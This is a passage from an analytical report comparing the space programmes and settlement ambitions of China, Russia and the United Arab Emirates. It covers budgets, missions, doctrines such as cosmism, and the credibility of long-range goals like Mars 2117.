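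CASC's computing plan is for "gigawatt-level space digital infrastructure", which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described as AI data centres and a challenge to SpaceX. A gigawatt is about ten thousand times the power that the International Space Station's solar panels supply. Generating that much would take about two and a half square kilometres of panels that convert 30% of sunlight into electricity. CASC gave no budget or number of satellites.

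The computers that China has put in orbit so far are tiny compared with large data centres on Earth. On 14 May 2025 it launched twelve satellites for ADA Space, a company in Chengdu, and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government. Laser links connect the satellites, and each can run an AI model with eight billion parameters. Together they can perform about five quadrillion operations a second, roughly as many as two or three of Nvidia's H100 chips. Large data centres on Earth have tens of thousands of such chips. The satellites are useful mainly because they can analyse data in orbit and send down only the results. Their owners eventually want 2,800 of them.

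In November 2025 Beijing's city authorities also presented a plan for a data centre of more than a gigawatt in an orbit 700 to 800 kilometres up, to be built in stages until 2035. *China is creating an institutional framework for a breakthrough in space computing*, an article on the website of a Ukrainian space agency centre, reports that China has set up two committees with overlapping responsibilities for space computing. It says Chinese industrial policy usually assigns different parts of a new industry to different institutions. The committees show that officials take orbital computing seriously, though the committees' work so far is on standards and coordination.

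Chinese engineers have been working on solar power stations that would collect sunlight in orbit, where there is hardly any night, and beam the energy to a receiver on Earth as microwaves. In 2022 researchers at the China Academy of Space Technology, a part of CASC, published a timetable that began with a 10-kilowatt test in low orbit in 2028. A one-megawatt station would follow in 2030, at a height of about 36,000 kilometres, and by 2050 a two-gigawatt station, which would produce about as much power as two large nuclear reactors.

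Publicly reported spending is small. A test base for the technology in Chongqing had a reported initial investment of 100 million yuan, or about $15 million. In 2022 a team at Xidian University used a 75-metre tower to send power 55 metres through the air. The high-orbit station would have to send it about 650,000 times as far. The five-year plan's entry on commercial aerospace lists "high-power energy systems", which could help, but not a power station.

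### Three engineers and their visions

Bao Weimin made the most famous Chinese forecast about space industry when he described an Earth-Moon economic zone at a seminar in autumn 2019. Bao, a rocket guidance expert, headed CASC's science and technology committee at the time. He predicted that China would solve the basic problems by 2030, have reliable transport between Earth and the Moon by 2040 and set up the zone by 2050. He said the zone might then produce $10 trillion a year, about 70% of China's GDP at the time of his speech.

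Neither the 2022 white paper nor the five-year plan's entry on deep space adopted the zone or the figure. The science plan to 2050 includes the "comprehensive exploration of cislunar space", the region between Earth and the Moon, but in a section on the Sun and its effects on Earth. However, CASC is now studying lunar and asteroid resources, another of Bao's interests.

Wang Xiaojun, then head of CASC's main rocket institute, the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, gave a more specific timetable for Mars in a video address to a space exploration conference in St Petersburg in June 2021. Robots would first collect samples and look for a site for a base. Crews would then leave for Mars in 2033, 2035, 2037, 2041 and 2043, and a fleet of ships would later carry people and cargo back and forth. Wang also suggested a "sky ladder", a form of space elevator, to cut the cost.

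Policy since then has not followed this schedule. Three years after Wang's talk, the science plan put crewed deep-space exploration after 2035, later than the first departure on Wang's schedule, and did not mention Mars as the destination. China has announced no crewed Mars ship, and the first Mars samples are due only two years before the first astronauts would leave. Zhang Jiajun, an associate research fellow at Shanghai's observatory, took a more modest view in the People's Daily in October 2026. Zhang argued that a human presence on Mars would require solutions for communication, transport and survival, according to Global Times' *China aims to return Mars samples around 2031, scientist says* (2026). Zhang considered using Martian resources to support people an open research question.

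Speaking to Chinese reporters, by most accounts in 2017, the Chang'e designer Ye Peijian compared the universe to an ocean and the Moon and Mars to disputed territories within it. The Moon was the Diaoyu Islands, and Mars was Huangyan Island, better known in English as Scarborough Shoal. He argued that later generations would blame China for staying at home while others occupied these places. At the time, Ye was also a member of the national advisory body that meets alongside the legislature every spring.

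The comparison to Scarborough Shoal makes the remark more worrying than a comparison to the Diaoyu Islands alone would be. China took control of the shoal from the Philippines in 2012 and has kept Filipino fishermen away from much of it since. But no Chinese government document has compared space to these territories, and the government formally says it respects the Outer Space Treaty, which rules out territorial claims. Ye wanted the government to pay for planetary missions, and an appeal to national territory was a good way to get politicians' attention.

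### Is there a doctrine of settlement?

Xi Jinping made his best-known statement on space in April 2016, when China celebrated its first national Space Day. The phrase "eternal dream" comes from the English version of the statement in the 2022 white paper. The Chinese is less grand and means something like "the space dream that we tirelessly pursue". In 2013 Xi told astronauts in orbit that this dream was part of making China stronger.

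According to the white paper, the space programme's purposes include a better understanding of Earth and the universe, peaceful use of space for everyone's benefit, economic development, national security and greater national strength. Nearly all of these are means to other ends. The exception is knowledge of the universe, which a government might want for its own sake, and telescopes and robots can supply most of it.

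Namrata Goswami sees the wealth of space as China's long-term aim. She has argued for years that China also wants a permanent presence on the Moon and, eventually, settlement. The evidence includes the statements by Ye and Bao, the plans for solar power and mining, and China's habit of completing its lunar missions in the order it announced. A country that plans decades ahead might well start with robots and a small base even if it wanted a city. In 2016 Zhang Yulin, a general who was then deputy commander of the crewed programme, said the space between Earth and the Moon would be strategically important for the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", Xi's phrase for restoring China's greatness. Zhang had far more authority than Ye.

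Some recent official language supports Goswami. A Chinese government paper of October 2026, *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance*, opens by calling space "a new home for the survival and development of humanity". Writing in Chinese in 2025 about space science in the new five-year plan, Wang Chi and colleagues said the field opens up new territory for human survival and development. Chinese researchers have also tested life support suited to stays much longer than a three-day visit to the Moon. In 2017 and 2018, volunteers at Beihang University in Beijing took turns living for a total of 370 days in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory that recycled almost all their air and water and grew much of their food.

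The same language can also be explained without a plan for settlement. Chinese officials also use "new frontiers" for the deep sea and the polar regions, where they want research, minerals and influence over the rules. The five-year plan includes a "deep-sea space station", which is not generally read as a plan to settle the ocean floor. After its opening sentence, the October paper is about sharing benefits, preventing an arms race and regulating companies, and none of its ten proposals concerns settlement.

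If China had a settlement doctrine, there should also be practical signs of it, and these are hard to find. Planners would need to know whether people can stay healthy and have children in low gravity, and they would need rockets, farms and factories on a scale far beyond the present programme. China would have reasons to keep military plans secret, but it would have to tell thousands of engineers about plans for a city. Lunar Palace 1 is weak evidence of such a doctrine, because it is a university experiment that would be equally useful at a small base, and American researchers built similar systems decades ago when the United States had no policy of settling the Moon.

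The evidence fits a policy of gaining access to space, staying there and strongly influencing how others use it. That policy could support settlement later, and Goswami is right that early investments would look much the same whether or not settlement was the goal. But official plans currently go no further than a supplied outpost and studies of space industry, and the boldest ideas come from people without the authority to approve them.

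### Where the AI plans and space plans meet

China has aimed since 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American export controls limit its laboratories' access to advanced chips, but the laboratories are still only months behind the leaders. The new five-year plan mentions AI more than fifty times, according to Policy Circle's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan bets on tech-led global power*, which cites Reuters.

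The plan's list of eight frontier technologies begins with AI and ends with deep space. The AI entry covers chips, software, data security and research on how models make decisions. Neither entry mentions the other's field, but the plan connects the two fields in its sections on satellites. China wants a single network for "communications, navigation, sensing, and computing", standard computers for its satellites, and software that can control satellites in groups.

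CASC's programme is more closely connected to AI. Its mining machines would need AI to work far from Earth, where radio signals take minutes to arrive, and its orbital computers would be a new place to run AI. Neither the plan nor CASC's announcement presents expansion into space as a reason to build more capable AI.

In China, state companies build the rockets and private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build many of the best AI models, but the Party's top leaders can direct or restrain them all. If those leaders ever gained concentrated AI power, they would already have launch sites, a space station and an industry able to build almost any aircraft or spacecraft. They could begin expanding into space without first persuading the owner of a rocket company.

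## Russia's space doctrine and what it can pay for

Russia is China's main partner in the planned Moon base, and its official goals in space are at least as ambitious as China's. They have included a permanent lunar base, nuclear-powered spacecraft and preparations for a flight to Mars. Russia inherited most of the Soviet industry that launched the first satellite and the first person. Yet since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia has not landed anything safely on the Moon or sent a working probe of its own to another planet.

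### What the official documents want from space

Russia's basic space law dates from 1993. The purposes named in the preamble to its current edition are developing the economy, science and technology, strengthening defence and security, and widening international cooperation. The 2004 edition also ranks the exploration and use of space, including the Moon, among the state's most important priorities, but Russia launched no spacecraft to the Moon in the nineteen years that followed.

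President Vladimir Putin approved a much fuller statement of policy, *Main Provisions of the Fundamentals of the State Policy on Space Activities*, in April 2013. It treats success in space as one of the main things that determine Russia's influence and status in the world. Its first priority covers access to space from Russian territory, support for the space industry, and satellites that serve the economy. Science is second and human spaceflight third.

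Even so, the deadlines were ambitious. Under the policy, Russia would have a new crewed spacecraft by 2020. By 2030 it would have a rocket able to lift more than 50 tonnes and would have flown people to the Moon. Regular flights and a permanent base would follow, and the list of ideas for the more distant future includes space elevators. For Mars, Russia would only prepare the technology for a crewed flight with other countries. If everything had worked, Russia would have reached the second expansion level, a supplied outpost.

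A new version came in January 2020, and all of Russia's space legislation follows it, according to a Russian statement published by UNOOSA (2023), the UN's space office. At a meeting in April 2021, Putin said that such ambitious goals needed "relevant resources", according to Interfax's *Putin orders govt to prepare document on priorities of state policies*.

The next version of Russia's space doctrine runs to 2036 and still needs Putin's signature. Roscosmos, the state space corporation, published the draft on 26 June 2026, and it is due to take effect on 30 December. According to NEI Magazine, its priorities include a nuclear power plant on the Moon by 2036, a large network of satellites in low orbit, and a new space station for research and manufacturing. Robotic missions to Venus and the asteroids would come after 2036, as would flights by nuclear-powered spacecraft, which NAMPA's *Roscosmos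 Proposes to Launch Flights With Nuclear Installation After 2036* (2026) also reported.

The draft gives private companies a larger role. Valentin Uvarov (2026), who directs a research centre on space policy, welcomed this in Kommersant's *Космос становится системообразующим*. He warned, however, that the decree would look good but lack substance without a new law, rules on access to state facilities and a coordinating body. He has an interest in such reforms, but his warning fits what happened to the 2013 deadlines.

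Russia's military doctrine of December 2014 lists other countries' plans to put weapons in space among the main dangers to Russia. It requires the armed forces to maintain the satellites that support them and to defend the country against attack from air and space. In 2015 the government merged the air force and the space troops into one service, the Aerospace Forces.

Russia's military interest in space is in Earth orbit, where it operates satellites for navigation, communications, spying and missile warning, and wants to be able to attack other countries' satellites. The doctrine gives the Moon and the planets no military role. On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a ground-launched missile, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Putin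 denied. Putting such a weapon in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty. A government could want all of these capabilities without wanting to send people beyond low orbit.

### The national project and its budget

In June 2025 the Finance Ministry approved 4.5 trillion roubles for a national space project running to 2036. Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, said the project now contained all the state's space programmes, according to Interfax (2025). Two weeks later, Interfax's *Putin endorses national space project* gave the total as 4.4 trillion, which is about $50 billion, or roughly two years of NASA's budget. www1.ru's *Where are you, Russian Elon Musk?* (2025) put the total at over 7 trillion, including money from outside the budget, and reported that Roscosmos wants private capital's share of the industry to rise from 5% in 2024 to 35% by 2036.

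Much of the public money would come after 2028. The prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, expected the project to need more than 1 trillion roubles in its first three years, which leaves about 3.4 trillion for 2029 to 2036, or 425 billion a year. The draft budget for 2028 contains only 334 billion, according to Кашеварова (2026), in *На космическую ядерную энергетику РФ хотят выделить 22,5 млрд рублей*. A future government would therefore have to raise annual spending by about a quarter.

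Russia's space budget is falling in real terms. www1.ru's *Более 900 млрд рублей за два года* (2024) reported a plan to spend 317 billion roubles on the state space programme in 2025. The figure for 2028 is only 5% higher, and Russian prices have been rising by more than that every year.

Russia still spends about 0.15% of its annual output on civil space. China spends an estimated share closer to 0.1% on its whole space programme, including military satellites. Russia's leaders are not neglecting space by this measure, but their economy is much smaller than China's and they are paying for a war. Planned defence spending for 2025 alone was about 13.5 trillion roubles, three times what the space project would receive in eleven years.

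The Moon gets a small part of the project's money. *В бюджет РФ на ближайшие годы заложили почти 60 млрд рублей* (Erin, 2026) lists 14.2 billion roubles for lunar spacecraft in 2027, rising to 22.2 billion in 2029, and another 10.6 billion for launches over the three years. The 2027 sum is about $170 million, or 4% of the national project's budget for that year. A new heavy rocket and the Russian space station would together receive nearly 60 billion roubles in 2027, and space nuclear power 22.5 billion. The lunar money is enough for a modest robotic programme, since India landed a probe near the Moon's south pole in 2023 for about $75 million, but it would cover little of the cost of landing people.

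### The Moon missions

Luna-25, Russia's first Moon mission since 1976, took off on 11 August 2023. Eight days later, an engine burn to lower its orbit lasted 127 seconds instead of 84 because the onboard computer was not receiving data from the instrument that measures acceleration. The lander crashed. Four days later, India's Chandrayaan-3 landed safely in the region where Russia had been trying to land first.

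The next mission, Luna-26, would spend three years in lunar orbit looking for water and hydrogen-rich soil. *Russia's Re-rendezvous with the Moon* (David, 2026) reports that technicians are testing its instruments for a launch in 2028. In the early 2010s the launch was planned for 2016, and in late 2024 it was planned for September 2027. Gennady Krasnikov, the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told RIA Novosti in October 2026 that Luna-26 and the landers after it were going to plan, but this was true only of the latest plan. Those landers, Luna-27A and Luna-27B, replace a single planned mission and would go to opposite poles of the Moon in 2029 and 2030.

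NPO Lavochkin, the company that built Luna-25, received the contract for the lunar power station. World Nuclear News reported that the state nuclear corporation Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, are also taking part. The plant would power the shared base as well as Russia's own rovers and observatory, though the rovers and observatory do not exist yet. Russia has some relevant experience, because the Soviet Union flew more than thirty small reactors on satellites, the last in the 1980s.

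Roscosmos's contract with Lavochkin for the power station is a weaker commitment than a signed contract would normally be, because Lavochkin is a Roscosmos subsidiary. The budget for space nuclear power is better evidence of serious intent, since it more than doubles between 2026 and 2027.

Some of that research would also help Zeus, a nuclear-powered space tug. Its reactor would generate electricity for ion engines, which expel charged particles at very high speed. These engines use little propellant but produce little thrust. According to NEI Magazine, Zeus would have a mass of more than 20 tonnes and a thrust of about 18 newtons, slightly less than the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. It would take months to spiral out from Earth orbit to the Moon with up to seven tonnes of cargo. In 2021 Roscosmos wanted to fly it in 2030.

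Landing Russians on the Moon is the goal that has been delayed the most. Черников's *Российские космонавты полетят на Луну после 2040-х* reports that the cosmonaut Ivan Vagner expects the first flights after the 2040s. Vagner does not set policy, but nothing in the budget suggests the flights will happen much sooner.

| Project | First announced date | Date in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Luna-25 lander | 2012 | Crashed in August 2023 |
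| Luna-26 orbiter | 2016 | 2028 |
| Luna-27 | 2017, as one lander | 2029–2030, as two |
| New crewed spacecraft | by 2020 | about 2028 |
| Russian Orbital Station, first module | 2025 | about 2028 |
| Zeus nuclear tug | 2030 | after 2036 |
| Lunar power station | 2033–2035 | 2036 |
| Crewed Moon flight | by 2030 | no firm date |

Luna-26 is already twelve years behind its first date, a far longer delay than any of China's lunar missions has had.

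### A station that changed orbit

In April 2021 Russian officials announced that the country would leave the International Space Station and build its own, with a first module in orbit by 2025. The International Space Station never passes much farther north than London, and most of Russia lies north of that. The new station would circle Earth almost from pole to pole, so crews could see the whole country and the Arctic shipping route along its coast.

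In July 2024 Roscosmos approved a schedule for the new space station, with the first module due in December 2027, the last in 2033 and a total cost of 609 billion roubles. In late 2025 officials gave up the polar orbit and chose the same angle to the equator as the International Space Station. Oleg Orlov, who directs Russia's main institute for space medicine, said the Russian modules already in orbit would form the new station's core. The most important of these, Zvezda, has been in orbit since 2000 and has leaked air for years. Engineers were still preparing the new modules in October 2026, according to Компьютерра's *Россия вывела на орбиту 60 спутников в 2026 году* (2026).

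Reusing old modules saves money, and the orbit's lower angle lets crews keep flying from the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. But the main argument for building a separate station had been its view of Russia. The officials kept the project's name after dropping much of its purpose, which suggests that having a national station matters more to them than what its crew would do. They also have a practical reason to continue, since Russia's cosmonauts would otherwise have nowhere to go once the present station closes.

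### Fewer launches and fewer customers

The Soviet Union made 99 launches in 1982, its busiest year according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Russia attempted 21 in 2022, 19 in 2023, and 17 each in 2024 and 2025, according to a count by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell reported in Starlust's *2025 marked a record-breaking year for global space launches*. The United States attempted 181 in 2025, and China attempted 92. The Russian news site Vesti counted 11 Russian launches in 2026 as of 23 August.

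The difference in tonnage is even larger. *Satellite statistics*, McDowell's running record for 2026 on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists about 59 tonnes put into space by Russia, 1,811 by the United States and 215 by China.

Russia raised its targets as its launch numbers fell. In August 2024 the government wanted 56 launches a year by 2030, according to www1.ru's *Russia to Conduct Over 50 Launches Annually from Its Cosmodromes* (2024). By June 2025 Bakanov was promising capacity for 66 a year by 2030 and 113 by 2036, as www1.ru's *Cosmic ambitions* (2025) reported. The 2036 figure is higher than the Soviet Union's 1982 total.

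The satellite target has been less stable. The government wanted 1,200 satellites in orbit by 2030 when it set the 2024 launch target. Five months later Yuri Borisov, then head of Roscosmos, spoke of about 650, not counting commercial satellites, according to www1.ru. Russia had about 400 in October 2026.

The decline of Russia's space program began before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Space Program After 2024* (2024) dates it to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and attributes it to sanctions, an embargo on advanced industrial equipment, a shortage of workers and a limited budget spread across too many projects. Russia also lost income when SpaceX began to fly NASA's astronauts in 2020. NASA had been unable to launch them itself since 2011 and had paid Russia tens of millions of dollars for each seat.

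Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine ended most of its remaining space business with the West. The internet company OneWeb moved its satellite launches to other rockets, and Russia stopped supplying engines for American rockets. The European Space Agency withdrew from the Luna missions and from a joint Mars rover that was nearly ready to launch. In 2024 Roscosmos estimated that it had lost 180 billion roubles in export income, more than half of a year's civil space budget.

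Russia's remaining launch customers are smaller. One recent flight carried three Iranian satellites and small payloads from Belarus, Qatar, Kuwait, Montenegro and Ecuador, among other foreign cargo, according to Behind the Black's *Russia completes repairs to Soyuz-2 launchpad at Baikonur*. Russia also has little backup capacity. When a service platform at the Baikonur pad collapsed during a crewed launch in November 2025, Russia had no other working pad from which to send people to the International Space Station.

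### Cosmism, a duty to settle space

Russia is one of the few countries with its own philosophy of space settlement, later called cosmism. It comes from several thinkers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who believed that humanity should master nature, defeat death and spread through the universe.

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, made the most demanding argument for settling space, which he considered a moral obligation. In writings that his followers published as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, he argued that living people owe their lives to everyone who came before them, and must repay the debt by using science to bring all the dead back to life. Earth would not have room for every generation at once, so people would have to settle other worlds.

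Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) read in Fedorov's library as a teenager and later worked out much of the theory of spaceflight while teaching at a provincial school. In 1903 he published the rocket equation, Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where Δ*v* is the speed a rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses before and after burning its fuel. To double the gain in speed, engineers must square the mass ratio, so rockets drop empty stages on the way up.

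Tsiolkovsky wanted spaceflight partly for moral reasons. He believed that all matter could feel, and that advanced beings had a duty to fill the universe with happy life and to painlessly end lower forms of life that suffer. A ruler with such a terminal motive for expansion might do terrible things in space.

Historians disagree about cosmism's influence. Asif Siddiqi's *The Red Rockets' Glare* (2010) describes how a popular enthusiasm for space, partly technical and partly mystical, helped inspire the engineers who later built Soviet rockets. Michael Hagemeister has argued that admirers began to assemble cosmism into a single school only in the 1970s. In any case, the Soviet government paid for large rockets because they could carry nuclear warheads. Sergei Korolev's design bureau built the R-7 as an intercontinental missile, and it went on to launch the first satellite.

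Russia's 2013 space policy ranks human spaceflight last and justifies the space programme by status, science and services to the economy. If cosmism shaped policy today, official documents should rank human spaceflight high, and the government should be spending heavily on ways to live permanently off Earth. The 2013 policy does call for research into how lunar and Martian gravity affect living things and whether they could survive years in space. Russia has done some of this research, including sending 75 mice into orbit for a month in 2025, but any country planning long crewed flights would need the results, whatever its philosophy.

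Cosmism is easier to find in names and ceremonies. In April 2013, a week before approving the new policy, Putin proposed naming the town beside the Vostochny launch site after Tsiolkovsky, and the town has carried that name since 2015. A future leader who wanted to settle space could easily present the project as a Russian tradition, but no leader has funded space settlement because of that tradition alone.

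### Talking about Mars

In a documentary released in March 2018, Putin said that Russia would launch a mission to Mars in 2019 and that crewed flights would follow. Russia has launched nothing to Mars since then. Its last independent attempt, Phobos-Grunt, launched in 2011 to bring back soil from one of the planet's moons but never left Earth orbit.

In April 2025, Putin told students at a Moscow technical university that Musk was obsessed with Mars, compared him to Korolev, and said that ideas which seem incredible often come true later. Around the same time, Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund and one of Putin's envoys, proposed cooperating with Musk on Mars and said Russia could supply a small nuclear power plant for the mission.

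Dmitriev's offer had some technical basis, given the Soviet reactors and the money now going into lunar power. But Musk was then a prominent member of Donald Trump's administration, with which Russia was trying to improve relations and negotiate over Ukraine. That gave Russia a reason to make the offer even if it had no interest in Mars. Dmitriev committed no money, and Russia lost nothing when no joint mission followed.

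### Why the goals outlast the money

Putin could cancel any of these projects, and parliament would not stop him. But cancelling a Moon landing would mean admitting that Russia no longer competes with the United States and China, and official policy treats that standing as one of the main purposes of the space programme. Postponing it avoids that admission and keeps work going to state companies, some of which badly need it. In August 2025 the new head of Energia, which builds Russia's crewed spacecraft, told employees that the company was in a critical position because of its debts.

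Frequent changes of leadership make delays easier to excuse. Roscosmos has had six heads since 2011, and each could revise the target dates without having to defend the old ones. Russia can therefore keep a space goal for decades even if no one is strongly committed to it.

While money has been short, Russia has kept its navigation and military satellites working and kept sending crews to the International Space Station, but its Moon landing has slipped by well over a decade. This is close to the order of priority that Putin approved in 2013. A shortage of money can't fully explain the choice, because the government has found far larger sums for the war.

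Russia is an unlikely home for concentrated AI power. Sanctions limit its access to advanced chips, many of its programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine, and models from its leading developers, Sberbank and Yandex, are far behind the best American and Chinese ones. A regime that did hold such power would have plenty of labour and rockets, both of which Russia is short of. Russia's leaders have never had to decide whether to build a Moon base at almost no cost.

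## The United Arab Emirates' hundred-year Mars plan

The United Arab Emirates want people to be living on Mars by 2117, a goal more ambitious than any in China's or Russia's official plans. The Emirates are a federation of seven hereditary monarchies with about eleven million inhabitants, most of them foreigners. They have no rocket of their own that can reach orbit, but they have a great deal of oil money and spend a growing part of it on AI.

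### The announcement

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and the country's prime minister, launched the Mars 2117 programme in February 2017 with Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi and now the country's president. They launched it at the World Government Summit, according to Gulf Industry's *UAE targets human settlement on Mars*. The two men had the power to commit their country, unlike the Chinese engineers with timetables for Mars.

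Gulf Business (2017) described the goal as a "mini city". Universe Today's *United Arab Emirates Has a Plan to Colonize Mars with 600,000 People* gives a population figure, but the government's web pages on the programme do not. The Mohammed bin Rashid Space Centre (MBRSC) in Dubai runs the programme and aims for a "sustainable colony". If "sustainable" means self-sustaining, the colony would be at the fourth expansion level.

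According to the UAE Government's *2030-2117*, the ruler told the space centre to prepare a hundred-year plan that would begin by training Emirati specialists in space science, AI and robotics. A team of Emirati and foreign scientists would also design the colony and look for faster ways to reach Mars, The Times of Israel reported. The government's description gives no budget for the settlement and no dates for the steps between training students and moving to Mars.

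One part of the programme did have a price. In September 2017 the two sheikhs launched Mars Science City, a research complex in Dubai that would cost 500 million dirhams ($136 million), according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid and Mohammed bin Zayed launch Mars Scientific City project* (2017). A crew would live there for a year in simulated Martian conditions. Four years later, officials had moved the project to a new site because houses were being built around the first one, and they had not yet chosen an architect. They hoped to open the complex in late 2024, according to The National's *Construction of Dubai’s Dh500m Mars Science City to begin next year*.

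Nobody appears to have announced an opening since. The UAE Government's *Space projects* still describes the complex in the future tense. Bjarke Ingels Group, the Danish architecture firm that drew the best-known pictures of it, lists its status as "Idea" in *Mars Science City*.

Mars 2117 is still an official goal, listed on the government's website as of mid-2026. In February 2025 Salem Al Marri, the head of the space centre, told a summit that the country eventually wanted people living and working on Mars (Saseendran, 2025, *WGS 2025*). He personally hoped to see an Emirati on the Moon within ten years.

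The country's newer plans are about business. The National Space Strategy 2031, adopted in 2026, aims to double the space industry's revenue and its number of companies, according to Ata's *UAE commits Dh44 billion to Mars, asteroid and space economy goals*. It also aims to make the Emirates one of the world's ten largest space economies. Neither Ata's account nor Khaleej Times' *How UAE aims to be among world's top 10 space economies* (2026) mentions a settlement.

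### What the Emirates have flown

The Emirates have kept some difficult promises in space. When they announced a Mars probe in 2014, they had no space agency and no planetary scientists, according to Scientific American's *How a Small Arab Nation Built a Mars Mission from Scratch*. The probe, an orbiter called Hope, reached Mars in February 2021, meeting its deadline of the country's fiftieth anniversary that December. It cost about $200 million and has returned ten times as much data as planned, according to SpaceDaily's *UAE extends Mars probe mission until 2028* (2026).

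A harder mission, the MBR Explorer, is due to launch in early 2028. It would fly past six asteroids and reach a seventh, Justitia, in October 2034, where it would release a small lander. Scientists would study the asteroids' origins and assess their resources and possible uses, according to Gulf News' *UAE's ambitious asteroid mission targets 2028 launch*. About 150 Emiratis are working on the project, and the government has set aside half the work for private companies (Xinhua's *الإمارات تستعد لإطلاق مهمة استكشاف حزام الكويكبات في 2028* (2026)).

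All of these projects have needed foreign help, as the table shows.

| Project | Position in late 2026 | Main foreign contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hope orbiter | At Mars since February 2021 | American university partners, Japanese rocket |
| Astronaut flights | 2019 and 2023 | Russian and American spacecraft |
| Rashid Moon rover | Lost in April 2023 | Japanese lander, American rocket |
| Rashid Rover 2 | Launch in 2027 at the earliest | American lander and radar, Canadian communications |
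| MBR Explorer | Launch in early 2028 | Assembly and testing in Colorado, Japanese rocket |
| Airlock for the Gateway, NASA's planned station in lunar orbit | NASA paused the Gateway in March 2026 | The station itself |

Emirati engineers do more of the work than they used to. They designed, built and tested the asteroid lander at home in under two years. *You can buy a satellite. You can’t buy a space industry* (Al Qubaisi, 2026) argues that the country became a space nation by building on what it learned from each mission. Al Qubaisi heads the UAE Space Agency and so is not a neutral source, but the lander supports the argument.

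The lack of a rocket is a more serious limit, because Emiratis can go only where somebody else is willing to take them. Adnan Al Rais, who managed Mars 2117, said in 2022 that the Emirates were following an international roadmap that would take crews to the Moon by way of the Gateway and later to Mars (Nasir, 2022, *Plan to build a base on Mars 'not a fantasy'*). NASA then paused the Gateway, for which the Emirates were to supply an airlock in return for an astronaut's place. The space centre could only welcome the change and promise to keep working with NASA (Khaleej Times, 2026, *UAE welcomes new direction as Nasa pauses Gateway lunar project*).

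The Emirates work with several foreign partners. As part of Mars 2117, an Emirati spent eight months in a sealed facility in Moscow that simulates a long space flight. Another spent 45 days in a similar habitat at NASA's centre in Houston in 2024, according to Dubai Media Office's *MBRSC announces commencement of new phase of second analog study*. In July 2026 the country announced a training programme with Chinese partners (The National's *UAE to boldly go with programme to boost nation's expertise in space* (2026)).

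### The reasons officials give

Emirati officials are unusually open about having goals other than reaching Mars. "It's not about reaching Mars," Omran Sharaf, who managed the Hope project, told reporters before the launch, according to a news article archived by News Sniffer. Sarah Al Amiri, then the space agency's chair, said the asteroid mission was meant to speed up "innovation and knowledge-based enterprises" (Dubai Media Office's *The UAE launches a new space mission*). Noora Al Saeed, a planetary scientist at the agency, said in December 2026 that the country's approach was never just about a destination (Pereira, in *UAE at 55*).

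The usual argument is that oil will not pay for everything forever, so the country needs scientists and engineers, and a mission to Mars may persuade students to become them. Ahmad Al Falasi, the space agency's chairman, said in The National's *UAE extends Hope probe's Mars mission to 2028* (2026) that more than 100,000 students and teachers had taken part in a programme linked to Hope, and that more students were taking science and engineering degrees. The rise in enrolment is weak evidence of Hope's influence, because the government has been promoting technical careers in many other ways.

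Another reason for the plan is national standing. Hope's arrival date suited an anniversary more than the science, and the new strategy sets a target for the country's world ranking. The space centre also hopes that research for a Mars colony will help with food, water and energy on Earth, which makes sense for a desert country that imports most of its food.

Mars is a means to these ends, and other projects could serve most of them. A government that wants engineers can get them by building reactors or chip factories, and may drop Mars if something else attracts students better. The rulers may really dream of Mars and find practical reasons easier to defend. Mohammed bin Rashid called exploring space an old human dream when he launched the programme. But the people running the missions had little to gain by playing down an ambition their own ruler had announced, so their statements deserve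 some weight.

### What a promise for 2117 commits anyone to

Mohammed bin Rashid was born in 1949 and would be 167 or 168 when the settlement is due. Almost every adult who heard the announcement will be dead by then, so the promise is even weaker evidence of what the ruler wants than most announcements are.

Even a government that expected to survive until 2117 would have little to fear from failing. Suppose failure would do it $1 billion of damage that year, and it discounts future costs at 5% a year. In 2017 that damage would have counted for $1 billion divided by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about $7.6 million. This is small compared with the value of worldwide publicity, and the damage would occur only if people in 2117 still cared about the plan.

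The Hope mission, by contrast, had a deadline only seven years away. The ruler's own subjects would see whether he met it, and a failure would have spoiled a national celebration. A distant goal can put similar pressure on whoever sets it only if it comes with nearer deadlines. The programme set one such deadline, 2024, for Mars Science City, but missed it, and nobody seems to have faced consequences. The Emirates have no elected parliament that could cut off the programme's money or demand an explanation, so the rulers can gradually abandon the goal without ever cancelling it.

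A goal set for 2117 can still affect what people do now, by giving officials a reason to pay for isolation studies and plant science students a reason to think someone may want to grow lettuce on Mars. But the effect of Mars 2117 on spending is easy to overstate, because officials often present Hope as a step towards the settlement even though they announced it three years before Mars 2117. The asteroid mission belongs to a separate programme of projects for the country's next fifty years. Only the isolation research and the plans for a science city clearly came from Mars 2117.

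Some projects have been finished long after their founders died. Work on Cologne Cathedral began in 1248, stopped around 1560 and was completed in 1880. The cathedral survived the break partly because worshippers had been using the finished choir since 1322. A half-built Mars colony would be much harder to pause, since its residents would need air and spare parts throughout the break.

The rulers could have bound their successors more tightly by setting money aside, but they have not announced a fund for the plan. One billion dollars invested in 2017 at 5% above inflation would grow to about $130 billion, in 2017 dollars, by 2117. Emirati state funds manage well over a trillion dollars, so the rulers could easily have afforded this, and it would have been a costly commitment in the full sense. A later ruler could raid the fund, but would at least have to take the money openly.

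### The city and the money

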